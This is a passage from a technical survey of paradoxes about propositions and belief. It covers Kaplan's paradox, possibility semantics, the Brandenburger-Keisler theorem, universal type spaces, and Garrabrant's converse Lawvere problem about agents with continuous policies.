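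The natural correction is to leave out descriptions that one could reject *a priori*, such as those with green scenarios. Whittle's second argument is aimed at this version. For any class *P* of scenarios, consider the claim that *P* is the only proposition anyone is questioning and that nobody has established anything *a priori*. Either this claim is true at some scenario, or someone could establish *a priori* that it is false. If someone could, Whittle assumes that there is a scenario where that is the only thing established *a priori*. So *P* has its own scenario in both cases, and the contradiction returns. (Strictly, he uses scenarios with a marked individual and time, to identify who is doing the questioning or establishing.)

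Lewis's reply therefore does not work here. Lewis could say that nobody could think a certain proposition, and nothing more followed. But if nobody could question *P* alone, then this must be knowable *a priori*, and there is another scenario where someone knows it. The weakest point in Whittle's second argument is an assumption it needs, that whatever is knowable *a priori* could be the only thing established *a priori*. This assumption resembles Kaplan's principle, with knowledge in place of thought, so anyone who rejects that principle has some reason to doubt it. If Whittle is right, though, any consistent theory must count as impossible some things that nobody could ever rule out.

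Chalmers holds that there are too many scenarios to form a set. He thinks that Lewis's reply to Kaplan depends on a limit to how many roles a mental state can play, and he sees no such limit for infinite thinkers. Given *κ* thoughts, for example, there are 2^*κ* combinations of them, and a thinker could have a further thought for each combination. He offers two ways to work with this many scenarios.

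One proposal, from Chalmers, is to divide scenarios into levels by how long sentences may be. At the lowest level, a scenario settles everything that finite sentences in a language with a countable vocabulary can express. There are at most 2^ℵ₀ of these scenarios, and they leave some things unsettled. For example, there are 2^(2^ℵ₀) functions from real numbers to real numbers but only 2^ℵ₀ infinite lists of finite sentences, so many functions fit the same descriptions. But Chalmers argues that any finite sentence that one cannot rule out *a priori* is true at some scenario of this level, which is enough for English. Most sets of these scenarios cannot be the content of anyone's thought at the same level, although they can be at a higher one. The levels resemble Kaplan's orders, except that Chalmers limits the length of sentences and not what they are about, so a finite sentence about all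 propositions is no special problem.

His other method, which he considers more fundamental, replaces sets of scenarios with rules for evaluating sentences. The rule for "there are particles" gives a truth value for any scenario, however many scenarios there are. Each sentence, even an infinitely long one, has one rule, and there is no reason to think that there are more rules than scenarios. Negation is also straightforward, because a rule can swap "true" and "false".

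Whittle had already warned that limiting propositions to those one can define would not be enough, because the troublesome ones have short definitions. "The only thing Ann is thinking is false" has a rule if any sentence does, and the usual contradiction follows if that is her only thought. Chalmers agrees that this part of the problem remains, but he regards it as a form of the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "this sentence is false". A theory might give both sentences a truth value other than true or false. Ann could then have the thought, but the theory would have to give up classical logic, as Jerzak does for paradoxical desires.

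A puzzle by Saul Kripke supports the view that this part has little to do with worlds. At a certain moment, a man tries to think of just one set of times, the set of all times at which he is thinking of some set of times that does not contain that time. If he succeeds, the set contains the present moment if and only if it does not. The puzzle involves neither possible worlds nor propositions, and nobody would solve it by saying that there are too many moments to form a set.

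### Partial possibilities

A final proposal replaces complete worlds with possibilities, which settle some questions and leave others open. A more specific possibility can refine another by settling more questions, and a theory can let this continue forever, with no possibility that settles every question. *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (2025) traces the idea to a 1981 paper by the logician Lloyd Humberstone, and Holliday's *Possibility Semantics* (2024) is devoted to it.

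For example, the possibilities might be the finite opening runs of an endless series of coin flips. Heads-heads leaves the third flip open, and both heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails refine it. A proposition is a set of runs that meets two conditions. First, if it contains a run, it contains every refinement of that run. Second, if every refinement of a run has a further refinement in the set, the set contains that run too. The proposition that the first flip is heads contains every run that begins with heads. No possible proposition describes just one world, because if a proposition is true at some run, the flip after that run divides the proposition further. There is also no possibility of heads forever. Every run has a refinement with tails in it, so by the second condition the proposition that tails comes up at some point is true at every run.

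*Another Problem in Possible World Semantics* (Ding and Holliday 2020) gives a principle that is consistent in this framework but fails in every model with possible worlds. Unlike Kaplan's, it does not use the words "every proposition" within the logic. The following principle shows how this can happen: if something could be so, then it could be so while Ann is wondering about it, and it could also be so while she isn't. If there are worlds, the principle fails for a proposition true at exactly one of them, because Ann would have to be both wondering and not wondering about it at that world. The coin-flip model has no such propositions, so we can let Ann wonder about any possible proposition in one part of that proposition and not in the rest.

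Kaplan's problem is different because, as Ding and Holliday point out, his principle conflicts with letting "every proposition" range over a complete algebra, rather than with worlds as such. A complete algebra is a family of propositions in which any collection, however large, has a disjunction that is also in the family. The sets of worlds form a complete algebra, and so do the propositions in the coin-flip model.

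We can see this by restating the counting argument without mentioning worlds. Suppose a complete algebra has *κ* propositions, and each could be Ann's only thought. For each proposition *p*, consider the proposition that Ann is thinking *p* and nothing else. These *κ* propositions are all possible, and no two of them can be true together. By completeness, any collection of them has a disjunction, and different collections have different disjunctions. So there are at least 2^*κ* propositions, which is more than *κ*.

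Replacing worlds with partial possibilities therefore does not save Kaplan's principle. In the free-logic model where "every proposition" ranges over the sets that contain or leave out only finitely many worlds, the principle is true even though the model has complete worlds and a proposition for each one. This family of sets lacks most infinite disjunctions, including the one that would be Prior's proposition.

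## The view that agents hold beliefs only about selected events

Kaplan's principle can be true if "every proposition" ranges only over some sets of worlds. Game theorists start with a restriction of this kind by deciding which sets of states a player can have beliefs about. They either choose an event algebra, which is a family of sets closed under "not", "and" and "or", or choose a language and keep the sets that its sentences describe. Then they ask whether a model can contain every belief about those events.

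Brandenburger and Keisler want rich models because players have to explain each other's behaviour. If Bob makes a surprising move, Ann will look for beliefs that would make it sensible, and she can't attribute a belief to him if the model lacks it. They cite two theories of rational play that rely on a model that contains every belief about the selected events. Both theories support backward induction, the method of solving a game by reasoning from its last move to its first.

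### Belief models and languages

In Brandenburger and Keisler's belief models, Ann and Bob each have a set of states. In each of her states, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and may rule out others, and the same goes for Bob. Each player has at least one state in which they rule out some of the other's states. As before, a player assumes exactly the set of states she considers possible, which is her strongest belief.

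A hole is a statement that is true in some state of one player but that the other player never assumes. A model is complete for a language if it has no holes in that language. By the earlier counting argument, every model has holes if the language describes every set of states.

Counting sentences and states does not determine whether a smaller language has a complete model. A language with countably many symbols has only countably many sentences, so a model with infinitely many states has enough to give each sentence its own state. If the sentences do not mention beliefs, a complete model is easy to build. Suppose they describe only what the players are wearing. We can list the statements that are true in some state of Bob's, match each with one of Ann's states, and let Ann assume that statement in that state. Then we do the same for Bob.

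The difficulty arises when the language can describe which states the players consider possible. Brandenburger and Keisler's main theorem is that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, however many states it has. This language has "not", "and", "or", "every state" and "some state", and can also express that a player in one state considers another state possible.

### The belief that Ann cannot have

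The proof depends on the belief that Bob assumes that Ann believes his assumption is wrong. Informally, Ann cannot hold this belief herself because she reaches a contradiction whether or not she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does, then the assumption she attributes to Bob is right, so she should not believe that it is wrong. If she does not, then that assumption is wrong, so she should believe that it is.

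This version does not clearly separate what Ann believes from what she believes about her own beliefs. The formal proof needs only her beliefs about Bob and his about her. In each of his states, Bob assumes the set of Ann's states that he considers possible, and he is right if her actual state is in that set. Let *D* be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. A state of Ann's belongs to *D* if Bob rules it out in every state of his that she considers possible there. Suppose that in state *x* Ann believes that Bob assumes *D*. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible in *x*, he considers exactly the members of *D* possible.

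- If *x* is in *D*, these states of Bob's leave *x* open. But by the definition of *D*, they rule *x* out.
- If *x* is not in *D*, at least one of these states of Bob's leaves *x* open. But it leaves open only members of *D*, so *x* is in *D*.

Both cases are contradictory, so Ann has no such state. If *D* has any members, the model therefore has a hole, meaning that either Bob never assumes *D*, or he does and Ann never believes that he does.

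*D* could still be empty. Brandenburger and Keisler rule this out for complete models with a chain of simpler beliefs, and the result is a list of six statements. Every belief model has a hole at one of them:

1. a logical truth
2. Bob rules out nothing
3. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
4. Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
5. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
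6. Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

Suppose there is no hole at the first four statements. Then Ann has a state where she rules out nothing, and a state *x* where she believes statement 4. If *x* were not in *D*, it would leave open some state *y* of Bob's that leaves *x* open too. At *y*, Bob believes that Ann believes that he rules out nothing. Since *y* leaves *x* open, Ann believes this at *x*, and since *x* leaves *y* open, Bob rules out nothing at *y*. So at *y* he leaves open all of Ann's states, and in every one of them she believes that he rules out nothing. In one of them she rules out nothing herself, so Bob must rule out nothing in every one of his states. But a belief model always has a state where he rules something out, so *x* must be in *D*, and *D* is not empty.

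A small model shows that filling one hole in the list creates another further down. In states Ann 1 and Bob 1, each player considers every state of the other possible, including any that we add later. In Ann 2, Ann considers only Bob 1 possible, and in Bob 2, Bob considers only Ann 1 possible. The statement "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing" is true only at Ann 2. Bob never believes it, because he considers Ann 1 possible in both of his states, and the statement is false there. We can fill this hole by adding a state where Bob believes the statement, but that creates another hole.

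| Added state | What it leaves open | Hole that it fills | Hole that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob 3 | Ann 2 | statement 3 | statement 4 |
| Ann 3 | Bob 3 | statement 4 | statement 5 |
| Bob 4 | Ann 3 | statement 5 | statement 6 |

The next repair, adding an Ann 4 who leaves open only Bob 4, fails. At Bob 4, Bob assumes *D*, whose only member is Ann 3, so Ann 4 should believe that Bob assumes *D*. But Bob 4 rules out Ann 4, which makes Ann 4 a new member of *D*, so Bob 4 no longer leaves open all of *D*. If we change Bob 4 to leave Ann 4 open too, Ann 4 is not in *D*, and Bob 4 leaves open a state outside *D*. Either way, adding Ann 4 makes it false that Bob assumes *D*.

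The theorem fails if players only have to *believe*, rather than assume, each possible statement, because we can then pair Ann's states with Bob's and let each player be certain of one state of the other. It also fails if only Ann has to assume every possible statement. For any set of states for Bob, we can give Ann one state for each non-empty subset and let her assume that subset in that state. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that the problem is specific to games, where each player needs enough states to assume the possible statements about the other's states.

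Self-reference, on the other hand, may not be essential. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (Karimi 2018) adapts a paradox by Stephen Yablo, in which each sentence of an infinite series states that all later sentences are untrue. In the adapted version, Ann believes at every moment that Bob assumes that at all later moments she will believe that his assumption is wrong. Ann then believes at a given moment that Bob is wrong if and only if there is a later moment when she does not believe this. Suppose there is a moment when she does not believe it. Then she believes it at every later moment. But believing it at the next moment requires a still later moment when she does not, which is a contradiction. So she must believe it at every moment, but this is also impossible, because it requires a later moment when she does not. No assumption in the series is about itself, though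 philosophers disagree about whether Yablo's original is implicitly circular.

### Languages without "not"

In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) examine what the proof requires and reduce the two-player paradox to a one-player diagonal argument, which they derive from a general theorem by William Lawvere. In the reduction, one of Ann's states reaches another if the first leaves open some state of Bob's that leaves the second open. If Ann believes at *x* that Bob assumes some statement about her, then *x* reaches exactly the states where that statement is true. Her belief about Bob's assumption therefore acts like an assumption about her own states. The reduction also works for longer chains, such as Ann believing that Carol believes that Bob assumes something about Ann.

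So far the argument uses only "and" and "some". The contradiction appears when the statement that Bob assumes contains a negation. Let *q* be the statement that Ann leaves open that Bob's assumption is right, which is true at the states that reach themselves. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes some statement built from *q*. Then *q* is true at her state if and only if that statement is true there. This is a contradiction if the statement is "not *q*", but not if it is "*q* or it is raining", because *q* and "*q* or it is raining" can both be true. Abramsky and Zvesper point out that there is also no contradiction for any other way of building statements that never turns from true to false when *q* turns from false to true. They also show that the argument is valid in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is true or false, so weakening the logic in that way does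 not avoid the contradiction.

This explains Brandenburger and Keisler's main positive result, which is that if each player has finitely or countably many strategies, there is a countable model that is complete for its positive language. The positive language has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but not "not".

The construction starts with a larger model. A state consists of a strategy and a type, where the type determines what the player thinks about the other player. Each type is an infinite sequence of coin flips. A player can assume any non-empty closed set of the other player's states, but no other set. There are no more of these closed sets than types, and a standard theorem provides a continuous matching of Ann's types with the closed sets of Bob's states in which every closed set is matched with at least one type. The same works for Bob's types. Every positive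 statement describes a closed set, so the model is complete for the positive language. A theorem of logic then yields a countable model that satisfies the same first-order sentences.

The language cannot include negation because the complement of a closed set is often not closed. In any model that is complete for its positive language, players can express that Ann leaves open that Bob's assumption is right, but not that she believes it is wrong. Players also cannot express some harmless statements. In the larger model, they can express that Bob rules out nothing, but not that he rules out something, because his beliefs can come arbitrarily close to ruling out nothing while still ruling something out.

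Abramsky and Zvesper construct other complete models by placing different restrictions on the sets that players can assume. In one, a player can assume any set with fewer than *κ* members, where *κ* is an infinite number such that any set with fewer than *κ* members also has fewer than *κ* subsets. By Cantor's theorem, every such model has at least *κ* states for one of the players. The set of all these states is too large for the other player to assume, so the other player always rules out some of them and can never be completely ignorant.

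### Type spaces

Most game theorists describe beliefs with probabilities. Ann's choice may depend on her credence in rain, on her credences about Bob's credence in rain, and so on forever. In three articles of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi replaced these infinite hierarchies with types. In a type space, each state fixes the facts of nature, such as the weather, and a type for each player, which is a single credence function over the states. For example:

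| Type | Credences |
|---|---|
| Ann 1 | 0.6 that it is raining and Bob has type 1; 0.4 that it is dry and Bob has type 2 |
| Bob 1 | 1 that it is raining and Ann has type 1 |
| Bob 2 | 0.5 that it is raining and Ann has type 1; 0.5 that it is dry and Ann has type 1 |

Ann's credence in rain is 0.6, and so is her credence that Bob is certain of rain. She is certain that Bob is certain that her credence in rain is 0.6. The three rows determine the players' beliefs at every level.

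Meier explains that a theorist who uses one small type space may leave out a type that matters. A universal type space removes this worry. A map from one type space to another is belief-preserving if it keeps the facts of nature the same and maps each type to one with the corresponding credences. A type space is universal if every type space with the same players and facts of nature has exactly one belief-preserving map into it.

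Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that a universal type space exists if the facts of nature form a compact space, such as a closed interval, and beliefs vary continuously from state to state. Others weakened these conditions, and in 1998 Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet removed the topological ones. They required only that the events be closed under "not" and countable "and" and "or", and that credences be countably additive. In 1999 they showed that without topological conditions some consistent hierarchies of belief do not belong to any type in any type space, so their universal space contains every type but not every consistent hierarchy.

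Pintér (2018) argues in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* that every hierarchy belongs to a type if the events at each level are limited to those that can be built from statements such as "Bob's credence in rain is at least 0.7". In Heifetz and Samet's counterexample, he writes, players can learn new things about the world just by working through their own hierarchy. His definition of a hierarchy excludes this. Whether every hierarchy belongs to a type therefore depends on which events the hierarchy is about.

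A type space is complete if every credence function over the selected events concerning the other players and nature belongs to some type. Pintér credits Meier with proving in 2001 that Heifetz and Samet's universal space is complete. The Brandenburger-Keisler theorem does not rule this out, even though their event algebra includes negation, because a credence function may have no strongest belief. If Ann's credence is spread evenly over an interval, she is certain that the point is in it. She remains certain after we remove any one point, but not after we remove them all, so there is no smallest set of which she is certain. A type space can therefore be complete without having a type whose strongest belief is *D*.

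### Finitely additive beliefs

Meier asked whether universal type spaces still exist if credences are only finitely additive, since Savage's axioms guarantee no more than that. Beliefs at the finite levels then no longer determine the rest, because, as Heifetz had shown, the same beliefs at every finite level can be compatible with two different finitely additive beliefs at the first infinite level.

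Meier's answer depends on which combinations of events count as events. Suppose that, for some infinite number *κ*, the negation of any event is an event, and so is the conjunction of any fewer than *κ* events. If *κ* is ℵ₀, this is an ordinary event algebra, which allows only finite combinations, while ℵ₁, the next infinite number, also allows countable ones. We can assume that *κ* is regular, meaning that no union of fewer than *κ* sets, each with fewer than *κ* members, has *κ* members. This excludes no cases, because if *κ* is irregular, events that are closed under combinations of fewer than *κ* events are also closed under combinations of *κ* events.

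Meier proves that a universal type space exists for every regular *κ*. He starts from sentences about nature, such as "the coin landed heads", and builds new ones with "not", with "and" applied to fewer than *κ* sentences, and with phrases such as "Ann's credence is at least 0.9 that". A state's description is the set of these sentences that are true in it. He then collects the descriptions of all states in all type spaces. A description determines how the coin landed and what credence each player has in each sentence, so the descriptions can serve as the states of a new type space. For any type space, the only belief-preserving map into the new space sends each state to its description, so the new space is universal.

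This construction fails without a bound on the size of combinations, because the sentences no longer form a set. Meier proves that no universal type space exists if there are at least two players and two possible facts of nature, and every set of states is an event. The same is true if only some sets of states are events, as long as the events are closed under combinations of every size.

His proof adapts an example by Heifetz and Samet. A coin lands heads or tails, and each player has a record of 0s and 1s. Ann's first digit is 1 if she is certain how the coin landed, and 0 if she has credence 1/2 in each result. Her second digit is 1 if she is certain of Bob's first digit, and 0 if she has credence 1/2 in each value. Her third digit concerns his second, and so on. Every record has only finitely many 1s, so Bob's finite-numbered digits become 0 permanently at some position. Ann's first digit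 after all the finite-numbered ones is 1 if she is certain whether that position is odd or even. The records can continue similarly through the infinite ordinals. Two states can agree up to any digit and differ at the next, so no level of belief determines all the later ones.

Suppose a universal type space exists, and let *κ* be a regular cardinal greater than its number of states. The type space with records of length *κ* has *κ* states, and no two of them have the same description. A belief-preserving map never changes a state's description, so it must send these *κ* states to *κ* different states of the universal space. This is impossible because the universal space has fewer than *κ* states. The proof uses only the fact that for any number of states, there is a type space with more states that all differ in what the players believe. It does not compare a set with its subsets, as Cantor's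 proof does.

This part of the problem arises only with at least two players. If Ann is the only player and always knows her own credences, her credences about nature determine all her other credences. A state then has to specify only the facts of nature and her credence in each set of such facts. These states form a universal type space even if every set of them is an event. The only credence functions over its states that this space leaves out are those of an agent who is unsure or mistaken about her own credences.

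### Hierarchies of preferences

Some theorists apply the same method to preferences. At the first level, Ann ranks acts whose outcomes depend only on nature. For example, she may prefer a bet that pays $10 if it rains to one that pays $10 if it is dry. At the second level, Bob also ranks acts whose outcomes depend on Ann's first-level preferences, such as a bet that pays $10 if Ann prefers the rain bet. At the third level, Ann ranks acts whose outcomes depend on Bob's second-level preferences, and so on. A preference type space replaces each type's credence function with a ranking of all the acts that depend on nature and the other players' types.

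Larry Epstein and Tan Wang showed in 1996 that the set of all preference hierarchies forms a type space if the facts of nature satisfy topological conditions and the preferences are suitably regular (reported in Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee, 2016, *Universal Interactive Preferences*). Yi-Chun Chen proved in 2010 that this space is universal.

Di Tillio (2008), in *Subjective Expected Utility in Games*, assumes much less about the preferences themselves. They must be reflexive (every act is at least as good as itself), transitive, and monotonely continuous. Monotone continuity means roughly that if an act is changed only on some event, and that event shrinks step by step to nothing, the change eventually makes no difference to a given strict preference. When Savage's axioms hold, this is equivalent to countable additivity, so it excludes most of the 2^(2^*κ*) rankings that those axioms allow.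 Di Tillio does not require agents to be able to compare every pair of acts. In return, as Ganguli and colleagues note, his result is for event algebras, which need only be closed under finite combinations. He also shows that a hierarchy of fairly simple preferences is enough to identify an agent's utilities and her beliefs at every level.

Ganguli and colleagues allow countable combinations of events without imposing the topological conditions. They require instead that finitely or countably many numerical scores represent each preference ranking. Each score must never fall when an act's outcomes improve. It must also be continuous, meaning that if a sequence of acts approaches a limit in every state, their scores approach the limit's score.

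The preferences themselves need not be continuous. Suppose Ann ranks acts by their payoff in rain and breaks ties by their payoff in dry weather. Act *g* pays 1 in rain and 0 in dry weather. For each *n*, act *f*ₙ pays 1 − 1/*n* in rain and 5 in dry weather. Ann prefers *g* to every *f*ₙ because *g* pays more in rain. But the limit of these acts pays 1 in rain and 5 in dry weather, so she prefers the limit to *g*. Her two scores, the payoff in rain and the payoff in dry weather, are both continuous, so the theorem covers her preferences.

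The proof first collects all the hierarchies of scores that occur in some type space and shows that they form a universal type space. It then groups together the types with the same preferences, because different scores can represent the same preferences, just as different utility functions can. This second step works only if an agent's preferences over acts that depend on finitely many levels determine her preferences over all acts. Finitely additive preferences do not always meet this condition, for the reason Heifetz found.

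An agent may also be unsure of her own utility function, unsure how to resolve that uncertainty, and so on. Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025) model this uncertainty over a compact space of outcomes and describe a "universal preference space" that contains all consistent levels of these preferences about preferences.

### What the selection leaves out

Brandenburger and Keisler raise the main objection to selecting events. A theorist can use first-order logic to describe the players in a belief model, so it seems arbitrary to deny the players the same language. But players who have this language can think about some statements that they can never assume, which makes the model incomplete. If the players are denied the language, the model is complete only because they cannot express those statements.

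The objection is strongest against the positive language, which has no negation. Idealization is supposed to remove limits on an agent's reasoning, and an ideal agent who understands a statement should also understand its negation. Event algebras avoid this objection because they are closed under negation. The complete type spaces of probability theory drop the requirement that every event be someone's strongest belief, but many reasonable credence functions have no strongest belief anyway.

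Conditions that look technical can change what a theory predicts. In *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) study the claim that players who are rational, believe each other rational, and so on at every level will play exactly the strategies that survive repeated elimination. Each round removes any strategy that is worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, and the next round applies the same test to the game that remains. In one of their examples, Bob has such a strategy, and Ann has a strategy that is good only if Bob uses his. The first round removes Bob's strategy and the second removes Ann's.

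The claim holds in a complete type space if the types form a compact space and their beliefs vary continuously. Game theorists often stated that it holds in any complete type space, but Friedenberg and Keisler prove that for every finite game, apart from some trivial ones, there is a complete type space where no state satisfies all the levels at once. In such a space, Ann can be rational and satisfy any finite number of levels of belief in rationality. But the set of types that do so shrinks at every level, and no type remains in it at all levels, just as no whole number is greater than every other. So a type space can contain every belief about the other player's types and still lack a hierarchy of beliefs that the theory needs. Friedenberg and Keisler also show that the standard axioms of set theory do not prove that a complete type space contains every second-level belief, that is, every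 belief about what the other player believes about the game.

One could reply that a theorist who selects events only leaves out beliefs that nobody could have. Moore's paradox helps to test this reply. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe it", although this may well be true. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows that the absurdity of believing it depends on self-knowledge. If Ann believes it, she believes that it is raining and that she does not believe it is raining. This is consistent if she can be wrong about her own beliefs, but impossible if, whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it.

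Statement 6 on Brandenburger and Keisler's list is that Bob assumes that Ann believes that his assumption is wrong. It resembles Moore's sentence in that it can be true but Ann cannot believe it, so Yamada counts it as a case of Moore's paradox in a broad sense. But the proof that Ann cannot believe it requires only that her beliefs be consistent, not that she have any insight into them. Yamada traces this to diagonalization.

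Yamada also proves that if consistency is the only requirement, an agent can believe any statement of ordinary epistemic logic that could be true. One simply adds a state where she leaves open only a state in which the statement is true. The failed attempt to add Ann 4 shows why this does not work for statement 6. The new state changes what Bob would have to leave open in order to assume *D*. So that hole is not an oversight by whoever built the model, and a theorist who leaves Ann's belief out is respecting a real limit. (A third player, Carol, can believe statement 6, because adding a state for her does not affect *D*.)

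The reply does not justify every omission from a selection. Ann can have "Bob rules out something" as her strongest belief without paradox, and a theorist who excludes this belief does so to keep the rest of the model complete. Brandenburger and Keisler pose the open problem of finding a logic that has complete models for every game, can express rationality and beliefs about rationality, and yields the standard theories of play.

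Whether there is a good reason for a particular selection depends on the kind of belief. If credences are countably additive, it is natural to stop at countable combinations of events, because the rules of probability then apply to exactly those combinations. Meier's results show that finitely additive credences provide no such stopping point. Each regular *κ* has its own universal type space, but for two or more players, a larger *κ* always allows distinctions between states of mind that a smaller one does not allow. A theorist who chooses one *κ* has a model that contains every type for that *κ*, but the theory gives no reason to choose it over the next.

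Making the players less than ideal does not help either. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends type spaces to players who may stop reasoning at some finite depth, such as someone who thinks about what others think but not about what they think she thinks. Its type spaces can model any belief hierarchy of this wider kind, but no universal type space contains them all.

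## The view that agents need only continuous or computable policies

Game theorists limit the events that players can have beliefs about. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that studies idealized agents mathematically, have instead tried limiting how an agent's behaviour can depend on what it observes. Suppose each agent either cooperates or defects, and all it observes is which agent it is facing. Its policy is then a function that gives its probability of cooperating with each agent. The researchers want to find a collection of agents in which every such policy belongs to some member.

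If every function counts as a policy, there cannot be an agent for every policy. For each set of agents, there is a policy of cooperating with exactly the agents in that set, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of agents than agents. But we might require an agent only for each continuous policy, which treats very similar agents similarly, or only for each policy that a program could compute.

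### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

In 1969 William Lawvere published a theorem that captures what Cantor's argument has in common with other diagonal arguments. Applied to agents, it concerns a table with a row and a column for each agent. The entry *E*(*x*, *y*) is a value describing how agent *x* treats agent *y*, so the row for *x* is *x*'s policy. If every permitted policy appears as a row, the theorem implies that every permitted function *g* from values to values has a fixed point, a value *b* with *g*(*b*) = *b*.

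To prove it, define a policy *h*(*x*) = *g*(*E*(*x*, *x*)), which applies *g* to how each agent treats itself. By assumption, *h* is the row of some agent *a*, so *E*(*a*, *x*) = *g*(*E*(*x*, *x*)) for every *x*. Setting *x* = *a* gives *E*(*a*, *a*) = *g*(*E*(*a*, *a*)), so *E*(*a*, *a*) is a fixed point of *g*.

Cantor's theorem follows. If the only values are 0 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, the function that swaps them has no fixed point, so the table cannot contain every policy. One missing policy is to cooperate with exactly those agents who defect against themselves. In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2025) points out that if all functions are permitted, a table can contain every policy only when there is a single value, because with two or more values some function has no fixed point. Lawvere's theorem can therefore produce interesting fixed points only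 in settings that exclude some functions.

The diagonal argument still applies to computable functions if their values are 0 and 1. Suppose a program could calculate every entry *E*(*m*, *n*) of a table whose rows, numbered by *m*, included all computable functions from whole numbers to {0, 1}. Another program could then calculate 1 − *E*(*n*, *n*) for each *n*. This function would be computable but differ from every row, so the first program cannot exist.

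When the values are probabilities and only continuous functions are permitted, Lawvere's theorem does not show that any policy is missing, because every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. The natural replacement for the swap is the function that turns *p* into 1 − *p*, and it has a fixed point at 1/2. In general, if neither 0 nor 1 is a fixed point, the function's graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so the graph must cross the diagonal. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers balls of any finite dimension. A function that returns 1 for probabilities up to 1/2 and 0 for all higher ones has no fixed point, but it is not continuous.

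Counting does not show it either. There are 2^ℵ₀ points on a line and only 2^ℵ₀ continuous functions from the line to [0, 1].

### Garrabrant's problem

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant asked whether a suitable collection of agents exists when policies must be continuous. The agents would form a topological space *X*, a set with enough structure to define continuity. Let [0, 1]^*X* be the space of continuous functions from *X* to [0, 1]. The problem is to find an *X* with a continuous function from *X* onto [0, 1]^*X*, or to prove that no such *X* exists. Garrabrant calls this the converse Lawvere problem in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017).

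The function from *X* to [0, 1]^*X* gives each agent its policy. It has to be continuous because agents react to one another. If a small change in Bob could completely change his policy, Ann could not respond continuously to his policy while observing only Bob. A solution would also connect two families of theorems. Lawvere's theorem underlies the results of Cantor and Gödel, while Brouwer's theorem and its relatives are used to prove that games have Nash equilibria. Given a space of this kind, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow from Lawvere's.

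No space works if the values are points on a circle instead of an interval, because rotating the circle by 90 degrees is continuous and leaves no point fixed. Any successful construction must therefore use a property of the interval that the circle lacks.

Sam Eisenstat showed that the match between agents and policies cannot be one-to-one and continuous in both directions. If it were, the agent *a* in Lawvere's proof would depend continuously on *g*, and so would the fixed point *E*(*a*, *a*). This would give a continuous way to choose a fixed point for every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, which is impossible. For example, the function that adds a constant *t* to each number and replaces any result outside [0, 1] with the nearest endpoint has only the fixed point 1 when *t* is slightly positive, and only 0 when *t* is slightly negative. The chosen point must therefore jump as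 *t* passes zero. So in any solution, either some policy belongs to several agents, or agents with nearly identical policies can be far apart.

The agents also cannot be the points of a line. For each positive whole number *n*, the policies of the agents between −*n* and *n* vary continuously over a closed and bounded interval. There is therefore a distance *δ*ₙ such that none of these agents changes its probability by as much as 1/*n* between two agents in [0, 1] that are less than *δ*ₙ apart. Now suppose a policy has infinitely many spikes in [0, 1], located closer and closer to 0, and the *n*th spike rises by 1/*n* within a distance of less than *δ*ₙ. This policy is continuous because the heights of the spikes shrink to zero. But the *n*th spike is too steep for any agent between −*n* and *n*, so no agent has this policy. Similar reasoning excludes every manifold (a space that looks like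 ordinary space of some dimension when viewed closely enough) and every countable union of manifolds.

### Whether the problem is solved

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, offers a proof that no space works. The proof assumes that some space does and transfers it to a restricted model of mathematics, which contains only some of the real numbers but everything a program could compute from them. Because Lawvere's proof is constructive, every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself in the model would then have a fixed point there. McCallum adapts a construction by Stephen Simpson to produce such a function without a fixed point in the model, which contradicts the assumption.

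This last step fails for the interval. If some fraction is a fixed point of the function, the model contains it. Otherwise, we can compute a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval and checking whether the function's value at the midpoint is above or below the midpoint. So every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself in such a model has a fixed point in the model. But *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) cites a result of Orevkov's which implies that a computable function from the square to itself can move every computable point. At best, then, McCallum's argument applies to agents with three or more actions, whose probabilities vary in at least two dimensions. Higuchi's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, mentions McCallum's result but does not reproduce the proof. Unless someone repairs the last step, Garrabrant's problem is still open.

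McCallum also gives a positive answer to an easier problem, which uses two notions of closeness for the same agents. Each agent is a sequence of 0s and 1s with ℵ₁ entries. Under the coarser notion, every continuous policy depends on only countably many entries, and there are 2^ℵ₀ such policies. Under the finer notion, agents are close only if they agree on a countable initial segment. There are 2^ℵ₀ ways to fill in the first ℵ₀ entries, so we can assign a policy to each and cover all the policies. A small change in an agent then doesn't change its policy, but only because the finer notion counts so few changes as small.

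McCallum concedes that these spaces may be too large for practical use. The forum post *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* suggests a smaller version, with an agent for every policy computable in polynomial time (roughly, time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). But the function that assigns each agent its policy is then not computable in polynomial time.

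The original problem has a positive answer if we change the background mathematics. Bauer and Hanson construct a topos, a kind of mathematical universe with its own logic, where the whole numbers map onto all infinite sequences of numbers in [0, 1]. If the agents are the whole numbers, a policy is such a sequence, so every policy belongs to some agent. Brouwer's theorem then follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. This is possible because, seen from outside, the topos contains only functions that a program could compute from one specially chosen sequence, using the same method however that sequence is written down. Inside the topos, the law that every statement is either true or false fails, as does a weak form of the axiom of choice. Cantor's argument still works there for sequences of 0s and 1s, and rotations still rule out using the circle in place of [0, 1].

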